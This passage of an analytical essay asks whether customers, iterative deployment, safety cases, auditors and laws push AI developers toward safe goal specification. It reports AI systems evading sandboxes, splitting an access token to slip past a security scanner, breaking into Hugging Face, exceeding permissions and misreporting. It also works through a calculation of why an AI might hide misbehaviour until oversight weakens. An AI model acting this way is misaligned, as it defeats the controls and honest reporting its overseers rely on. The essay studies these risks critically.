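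In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning customers. He thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be very good at manipulating people, and Davis replied that such a machine would need a good grasp of what people consider moral. He could not see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow that morality. He suggested naming some admirable people, all dead so that the machine couldn't influence them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

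Davis admitted that his rule would be useless until machines understood a great deal. Current language models can probably guess fairly well what Florence Nightingale would have disapproved of, but that ability alone doesn't make them act on their guesses.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI researcher, trusted developers to be competent. He said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding safeguards later (The Next Web, 2019). In 2023 he told reporters in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023).

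The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed with Bostrom about much, including how quickly a human-level machine might become far more capable. But Goertzel objected in a 2015 review of Bostrom's work that a machine people build, teach and use is not a random choice from all possible minds. Bostrom can imagine a superintelligence with any goal, but that tells us little about which goals real machines will have.

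Only Pinker's phone is strictly about what people will buy, and he offered no sales figures. There is some evidence for his view, though.

### A small model that people preferred

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Few goals are easier to specify, because the text contains the right answer. But a model trained this way makes an awkward assistant. When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might answer with a list of similar requests, since such lists are common on the web.

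Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked models' answers. The researchers trained another model to predict these rankings, then used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT. On requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

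This counts against the first two steps of Bostrom's argument as well as the third. The cheap goal did not produce the more impressive system, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to replace that goal. A programmer who cared only about impressing people would have done better to spend some money on finding out what they wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that, even after this remedy, InstructGPT usually followed a user's instructions when doing so could cause harm. When they told it to write something toxic, its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had made the model better at serving its users, which is what customers pay for, but this may harm the people those customers write about.

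Buyers who can inspect a product also behave much as Pinker would expect. AI companies that buy training environments told Barber and Denain that they cared most about whether a grader resisted reward hacking, and their engineers can check the grader for loopholes. Clients on Freelancer.com were less able to inspect what they bought, and many developers would have sold them a registration page that worked but left the passwords readable.

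### Harms that buyers don't see

Suppose a small firm buys an AI assistant to pay its bills. The firm receives 200 invoices a month, and the assistant pays a forged one about once in every 24,000 invoices, or once in ten years. Each forgery costs $60,000, so the average loss is $6,000 a year. A rival product makes half as many mistakes and costs $1,000 a year more. It would prevent $3,000 in losses a year on average, so the firm should buy it. But in any year about 90% of the cheaper product's customers lose nothing to forgery, and they can reasonably tell each other that it works perfectly.

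Someone with records from 10,000 such firms would see the difference at once, since there would be about 1,000 forged payments a year with one product and 500 with the other. Pinker's 2019 essay describes a similar process. Deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers rather than shoppers, and says they used accident statistics to write rules and change designs.

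A single customer can sometimes force a company to correct a fault. In 1994, a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions wrong. Most owners would never have encountered the fault, but after a public outcry Intel offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million for this and related costs. One expert's discovery had this effect because anyone could confirm it with a single calculation. It is much harder to prove that an AI product is faulty from one forged invoice that it missed at one firm.

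Delay weakens the pressure in a different way. Imagine a homework tutor that costs $20 a month and simply gives pupils the answers. Homework takes half as long, the marks are excellent, and the parents renew every month from September until the exam in June. By then they have paid $180. If the result is poor, they still don't know how their child would have done with a tutor that made her work, and that tutor may have lost most of its customers in the autumn. (The flattering version of GPT-4o also won approval before its users had lived with the advice.)

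The buyer may also gain from the harm. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an AI agent to increase bookings, and the agent posts false complaints about the restaurant next door. This earns the owner $2,000 a month and costs the neighbour $3,000. The owner sees only the extra bookings, and may switch to this agent from a more scrupulous one that brought in less. The neighbour can complain or go to court, but can't cancel the owner's subscription. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the neighbour when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

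In the Future of Life Institute dialogue, Russell used fossil fuels as an example of harm to outsiders. He borrowed an idea from the inventor Danny Hillis, who compared a company to an algorithm that maximises a badly chosen objective, such as quarterly profits. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage that fossil fuels do to others. His explanation may well be the better one, but it still means that the market did not correct the harm, because people kept buying a product that worked very well for them and harmed third parties.

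Pinker's example of the car has the same weakness. Drivers want brakes, so a car without them would not sell. But the catalytic converter mainly protects everyone else's air, and American carmakers began fitting it widely in the 1970s to meet federal limits on exhaust fumes.

### Does it help to have many goals?

Pinker objected that frightening stories about AI always give the machine a single goal, while engineers give real products many. Russell answered that the number makes no difference, because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and people will leave things out of it. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things they value, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

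He added that an optimiser will typically push whatever is missing from its goals to an extreme. Suppose, for example, that a heating controller balances warmth against cost and has no term for humidity. If drier air saves even a cent a day, the controller can improve its score by making the air as dry as the equipment allows, because its goal sets no limit on dryness. The people in the building would accept slightly dry air, but not air dry enough to crack the furniture.

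Customers would complain about cracked furniture, and the maker would add a term for humidity to the system's objective. Pinker's argument works best for faults like this one, which buyers notice early and can blame on the product. Russell's argument applies better to a system so powerful that its first mistake would be a disaster. Pinker doubted that anyone would build such a system, let alone connect it to everything before testing it.

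Russell recalled that LeCun had written to him on Facebook that there was no real risk, because a developer would have to be extremely stupid to deploy a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing what people see by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped this years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

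Russell tells this as a victory, and it does show that capable people had put a poor goal into a system used by an enormous number of people. It also shows that they later replaced that goal, as LeCun would expect. We can't tell from the exchange how much harm the old goal did in the meantime.

### Release, learn, repair

LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of cars and aeroplanes. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he expects "iterative refinement" and accepts that slight mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with those technologies. He told Time that airliners became very safe only after decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. Nobody would have put a thousand passengers on the first transatlantic jet without testing it.

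OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use it, and improves the safeguards. The evidence about testing in earlier sections makes this attractive, because if some faults appear only in use, another month in the laboratory may not reveal them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI had built a model that could work on a problem unsupervised for a very long time, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When some of OpenAI's staff began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured.

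In one case, the model was trying to improve the training of a small language model for a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it tried to follow the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on the public site GitHub. The software meant to isolate the model blocked the submission, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in that software, found one and posted the result. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

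In another case, the model found that other systems had already solved its problem, and tried to extract their private solutions from the scoring computer. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password for software. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner never saw the whole token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

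The token case is awkward for Davis because the model evidently understood that the scanner was there to stop it, yet still disobeyed the rule.

OpenAI paused the model and turned these failures into new tests. It also found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. Because each step of the token trick might have looked acceptable by itself, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a few of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. Staff then regained limited access.

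This is good evidence that a company can learn from use and act on what it learns. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gave no figure for how much more the safeguards caught, and the model doesn't always behave the same way when a task is replayed. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, including one in which the model ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

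OpenAI published the account on July 20, 2026, the day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. In it, the company reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since staff had regained access several weeks earlier. The break-in doesn't contradict that, because it happened in a cybersecurity test, not in the everyday use that the monitor covered. But lessons from one part of the company had evidently not protected another part in time.

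### Who has to prove what

The pause also worked because few people had the model. OpenAI could withdraw the model from its own staff, but it could not withdraw the contest entry in the same way. It closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six consecutive record-breaking entries later cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, used the idea in an entry and credited the source. The idea was a better way to train a small model and hurt no one, but instructions for something dangerous would have spread just as easily.

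So the case supports a limited, monitored release more than a public one. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in March 2025. OpenAI had just published an account of its safety methods. In it, the company presented its 2019 decision to hold back the GPT-2 model for fear of misuse as excessive caution, from a time when its staff expected powerful AI to arrive suddenly.

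*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported Brundage's reply. Brundage, who had taken part in the decision, said it was not based on any such expectation. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He feared that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who was worried, and that without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger the company would "just keep shipping".

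The burden of proof matters because a delay can be worthwhile even when a model probably has no fault. In a hypothetical case, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a fault that would do $1 billion of damage. Waiting a month to find out would cost $50 million, while releasing now has an expected cost of $100 million, so waiting is the better choice. But a manager who wants proof that the fault exists will release the model, and nine times out of ten there will be no fault. After a few such launches, the people who asked to wait will look like alarmists.

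Nolan also quoted Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. Trager doubted that OpenAI's releases would always meet that condition. The long-running model is a fair example. Engineers had learned from earlier models to expect that a model would stop and go back to the user when it was blocked, but the new one kept trying other ways to continue.

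David Robinson objects that releasing first and repairing later guarantees periodic failures. LeCun might accept that, since cars and aeroplanes failed periodically too. The disagreement is about how bad the worst failure could be, and whether anyone could still repair the system after it.

### Why early shortcuts are expensive to undo

A shortcut that saves effort now but creates more work later leaves what programmers call technical debt. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google explained why this debt builds up easily in systems that learn. In ordinary software, a programmer can often change one part and leave the rest alone. In a learned system, the parts have adapted to each other, so changing one affects all the others.

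One trap they described is a chain of corrections. Suppose a news site ranks articles with a model trained on clicks, and the model scores articles with alarming headlines 10 points too high. Retraining it would take months, so an engineer instead adds a second model, which learns to subtract 10 points from those articles, and the rankings look fine. Two years later, another team replaces the first model with one that scores every article correctly. The second model still subtracts 10 points, so an accurate report of a real emergency now drops down the page.

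The repair has made the site worse, so the team may well conclude that the new goal was a mistake and restore the old one. To make the repair work, the team would have to retrain both models together and find every other program that uses the scores, including some whose owners never told anyone they were using them.

Sculley and colleagues were drawing on experience and did not measure how often this happens. Some repairs are also easy. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o when it found that the update flattered people, so it could go back within days. Going back works when the fault is recent, but it works less well for a goal that a company chose years ago and has built its other systems around.

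LeCun's mechanism for adding terms later has a similar problem, since somebody has to build it early. Russell proposed machines that are uncertain about what people really want, and so have a reason to accept correction. He acknowledged that such a machine might instead change people's wishes to suit itself, and that no one had worked out which kinds of influence are acceptable. A programmer in a hurry to get the AI working could easily leave this work for the next version.

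### A system that resists repair

Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a machine protects its goal by behaving well until nobody can stop it. Goertzel's review quotes him as expecting such a machine to cooperate more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to turn. If Bostrom is right, whether developers can repair a system at all would matter much more than what the repair costs.

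A rough calculation shows why a machine might wait to misbehave. Suppose it values being free to pursue its own goal at 100 points and being retrained at 10. If it misbehaves now, its developers have a 95% chance of catching it and retraining it, so it can expect 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5 points. If it waits until it is more capable and they have only a 10% chance of catching it, misbehaving would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 points. Even with a 50% chance that the developers retrain it in the meantime for some other reason, waiting is worth about 50 points.

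Better monitoring today would make little difference. If the developers raised their present chance of catching the machine to 99%, misbehaving now would be worth about 11 points, and waiting would still be worth 50. They would see fewer faults and might think that their repairs were working. Monitoring that stays good would help. If they still had a 95% chance of catching the machine later, waiting would be worth only about 12 points, and the machine would do slightly better by showing its fault at once.

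Bostrom therefore doubted that developers could learn to control such a machine by trial and error, though he expected the method to help them build it. Trial and error depends on seeing failures, so it is of little use when the system has a reason not to fail yet.

The argument holds only if a machine has one stable goal, understands its situation well and has enough self-control to hide its intentions for months. Goertzel thought Bostrom had shown that this was possible, but not that it was likely. He suggested looking for treacherous turns in weaker systems to find out what conditions produce them. He also thought that machines with a fixed goal might lose out to machines that are free to change. Pinker pointed out that people are as hard for a machine to predict as for its testers, so a plan to deceive everyone would probably go wrong somewhere.

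Davis's more practical answer was to put a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts off the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. This would be useful against a robot that was visibly misbehaving, but nobody would send the signal to one that was behaving perfectly. A language model that runs as many copies in several data centres is also harder to switch off than a robot.

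The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's long-running model broke the rules early, while staff were watching, and explained what it was doing, which gave OpenAI the chance to repair it. This was the opposite of what Bostrom feared. But employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have since described newer models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. A treacherous turn would need this ability, but these accounts don't establish that any of the models has a long-term goal to protect.

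### What each side would have to see

In the LessWrong discussion *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a commenter suggested that the real disagreement with LeCun was about how much warning people would get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop if they could not make their systems safe. Russell and the optimists disagree less about warning than they seem to. Russell told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because there would probably be early warnings.

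Stopping is harder to count on, because every company that could build the system would have to follow LeCun's "you just don't build it." If each of five companies has a 90% chance of heeding a clear warning, and they decide independently, the chance that all five heed it is 59%.

People who trust customers to correct the neglect should change their minds if a product keeps selling well after its harm to outsiders has become public, with no law or lawsuit to stop it. People who trust later repairs should change theirs if a fault goes unnoticed in a careful, limited release and then does serious damage, or if a model behaves better when its inputs suggest that someone is watching and retraining fails to remove the difference. LeCun would be proved wrong if a company concluded that its system was unsafe and built it anyway.

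Bostrom's supporters have a harder time saying what would persuade them, since a machine waiting for a chance to act on a hidden goal would also behave well. They could still agree in advance on tests that would be likely to expose such a goal. One team could deliberately train secret goals into a series of models, and another could try to find and remove them without being told what they were. If the second team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, and the goals did not come back, late repair would look much safer than Bostrom thought. If it succeeded only with the weaker models, developers would need to catch the faults before the models became too capable for the repairs to work.

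## What has been tried to change the incentives, and has it worked?

Where customers and later repairs don't correct developers' neglect of safe specification, somebody has to change what developers gain from it. AI companies and governments have tried several ways to do this, many of them since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. There is some evidence about what these measures cost, but very little about whether they make systems safer.

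### Writing the requirement down

The students in Bonn protected passwords only when the instructions asked them to. Published documents that describe how a language model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, serve as similar instructions for the people who train it. If the document includes honesty, an engineer whose grader rewards a convincing lie can no longer say that honesty wasn't part of the job.

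The request does little unless someone checks the result, and OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. To check a rule such as "ask before using an outside service", a company could write 500 tasks in which an outside service would be useful and count how often the model asks. It would also need to decide in advance how many failures to allow, because a manager facing a launch deadline would otherwise probably choose a limit that the model already meets.

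OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such tests can matter. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model exceeded its permissions and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). This is only one model, however, and it is easier to see that a model is worse than its predecessor than to judge whether the predecessor was good enough.

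### Making safety a condition of going ahead

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a form that many company policies take. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company delays it until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to make it do so. People can agree to this even if they disagree about how soon such a model will exist. The commitment also changes the incentive, because unfinished safety work now delays the launch, so a manager who cares only about the launch date has a reason to fund that work early.

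The weak point is that the company usually runs the capability test itself. Suppose it must add protections if novices using the model complete more than 50% of the steps in a test. The true figure is 52% and each result has a standard error of 5 points, so about one test in three comes out below 50%. If the company runs the test three times and relies on the lowest result, it has a 72% chance of avoiding the extra protections.

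A threshold did slow OpenAI's work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on August 7 that its Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. But the company had linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in less than a month earlier, so we can't tell how much of this it would have done because of the threshold alone.

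OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

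That last rule changes the burden of proof. Under it, the staff who let the ExploitGym test continue in June would have had to show that the alert was false. But they might still have convinced themselves that it was, and a model got past the new safeguards in September.

### Safety cases

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader condition. A company would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should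 be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

In a safety case for a training run, a developer might claim that no agent will break into an outside computer. Three smaller claims could support this: the graders don't reward agents for breaking out, the agents have no route to the internet, and the monitors would catch an attempt in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as results from having strong models attack the isolated environment. A reader can then see which part of the argument is weak. In the ExploitGym test, for example, the graders accepted answers that agents had obtained by forbidden methods, so the claim about graders would have failed.

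The proposal also deals with the faulty tasks found in OpenAI's training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes having AI agents and people check the training data, and using graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalised for its reasoning may learn to hide it.

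A team that has spent months preparing a training run will tend to find its own safety case convincing. Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) describes how OpenAI tries to correct for this. Another employee looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

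If three reviewers judge a bad safety case independently, and each has a 50% chance of recognising that it is bad, at least one will veto it 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority would reject it only half the time. Giving each reviewer a veto also causes more false alarms. If each wrongly rejects one good case in ten, together they will block 27% of the good ones. In practice the reviewers work for the same company and know the same release date, so their judgements won't be fully independent.

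OpenAI also wants performance reviews to hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety, which bears on the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. If the developer with the doubled bonus would lose it by spending less than 20 hours a week on safety, she would spend 20 instead of 10, and her week would be worth $2,700 to her employer instead of $2,100. Her employer would still need a way to know whether she had spent those hours well.

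By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, or from employee use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow releases, so they appear to have some effect. It is harder to say whether they prevent accidents, because serious accidents are rare enough that a few months without one would prove little.

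### Letting outsiders look

All of the reviewers in OpenAI's proposal work for the company that wants to train the model. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Some bank supervisors already work alongside bank staff in this way.

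METR's investigation at OpenAI suggests what outside evaluators could add, since the investigators challenged the company's own explanation of the attack on Hugging Face, though they arrived only after it happened. An evaluator already there in May might have heard about the impossible spreadsheet task or the agents exchanging messages without permission.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. They have had little time to produce results, and their access doesn't give them the power to stop anything. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous release or training run. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects such decisions to involve disputed judgements because the science of assessing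 these risks is immature, but he would still trust companies less than the government to make them.

Auditors also face financial pressure, because a firm that earns most of its income from three AI companies could lose a third of its business by failing one of them. California's legislature has passed a bill, AB 1405, that would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. Another, SB 813, would set up a process for approving organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI endorsed both bills on September 9, while they were on their way to the governor (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane said the company had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

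Protecting staff who report problems can help only if somebody acts on the report. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but an engineer who writes graders may not be covered. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring reached top executives, but they needed to tell someone who didn't have a model to release, and an embedded evaluator could fill that role.

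### Laws and the White House accord

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to models OpenAI uses internally. The limited coverage of internal models matters because a rule that begins at release would cover a flattering chatbot but could miss an accident during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

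New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the state has not yet been able to enforce it. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported the act, as well as SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. He hopes states will adopt similar rules that Congress can later turn into national law.

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. From August 2026, the European Commission was due to have the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. If obeying a rule would cost that company $500 million by delaying a launch, and it cared only about money, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of receiving it were above about 42%. A small chance of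 a large fine may therefore deter violations less than an evaluator who is likely to notice them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, has no such penalties. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It does include Meta and xAI, which have said much less about their own safety work than OpenAI and Anthropic have.

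Lawsuits could also make companies pay for harm to outsiders. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst accidents.

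No one has published a measure of how any of these laws has affected the care companies take in specifying goals or testing models. Measuring this would require comparable launches before and after each law, but the Hugging Face incident and the arrival of far more capable models also changed the companies' behaviour during the same months.

### Slowing down together

A company that delays a release by a month to do more safety work gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so companies have a reason to seek the kind of agreement that the teams in the race model lacked. Amodei proposed that AI companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and that their governments then seek an understanding with countries such as China. He noted that some kinds of cooperation between competitors raise legal difficulties and would need government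 support. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the trust these agreements require, because companies would no longer have to rely on their rivals' own assurances.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to plan a joint standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

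According to Li Jia's report for Wallstreetcn (2026), SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be among the first companies it assessed. Some in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, and someone who had worked on an earlier industry group doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. If Meta stays out and keeps its usual pace, it will gain a competitive advantage from the members' caution.

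Anthropic also acted without waiting for an agreement, delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

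Lifland estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research during the delay, and a run that starts in January can use whatever that research finds in December. The estimate is a forecast from a model of AI progress, but it shows why a pause can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length.

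Lifland expected more from a waiting period between building a model and using it to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If that policy lasted until AI had taken over AI research, his model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which the model predicts would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland would prefer a direct limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, so there would be less to argue about.

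It is also hard to confirm that a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The commentary still accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company told investors about the delay before its shares began trading, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

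Amodei believes that one company's example can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei claims that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this effect is real but objects that Anthropic has to build leading models to have that influence, which makes its rivals hurry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, but it had its own reasons to reassure the public that month.

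### Two policies that changed

Voluntary rules are most useful when a developer would profit from breaking them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten theirs to take competitors' actions into account.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the danger. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that strict limits on its own systems may protect people much less once a dangerous system is available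 elsewhere.

Letting OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival releases a less safe system makes sense if the two systems are equally easy to misuse and everyone who wants one can already get the rival's. The objection is that the required level of safety then depends on the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards are at 80 on some scale and a rival releases a system at 40, the clause could let OpenAI drop to 45. Another company with a similar clause could then compare itself with either of them. OpenAI also judges whether the clause's conditions have been met, and does so when it has the most to gain from deciding that they have.

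Anthropic's earlier policy went further than most. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that it defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the protections were not ready. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on a published plan for safety work, regular reports on risk and outside review. An appendix of commitments related to competitors remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July.

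Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic (2026) also described the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The competition argument resembles the race model. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the most powerful systems will come from less careful companies, and stopping may not have made anyone safer.

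Critics answered that the pledge had been valuable because it was supposed to hold under exactly this pressure. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and had encouraged him to hold the company to it. A defender of the revision agreed there that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

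That conclusion seems too strong, since Anthropic delayed a training run nine months later though no pledge required it. But the company was then under far more public scrutiny than in February, and it had recent models to sell. The delay also ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, whereas the old policy named the protections that had to be in place first.
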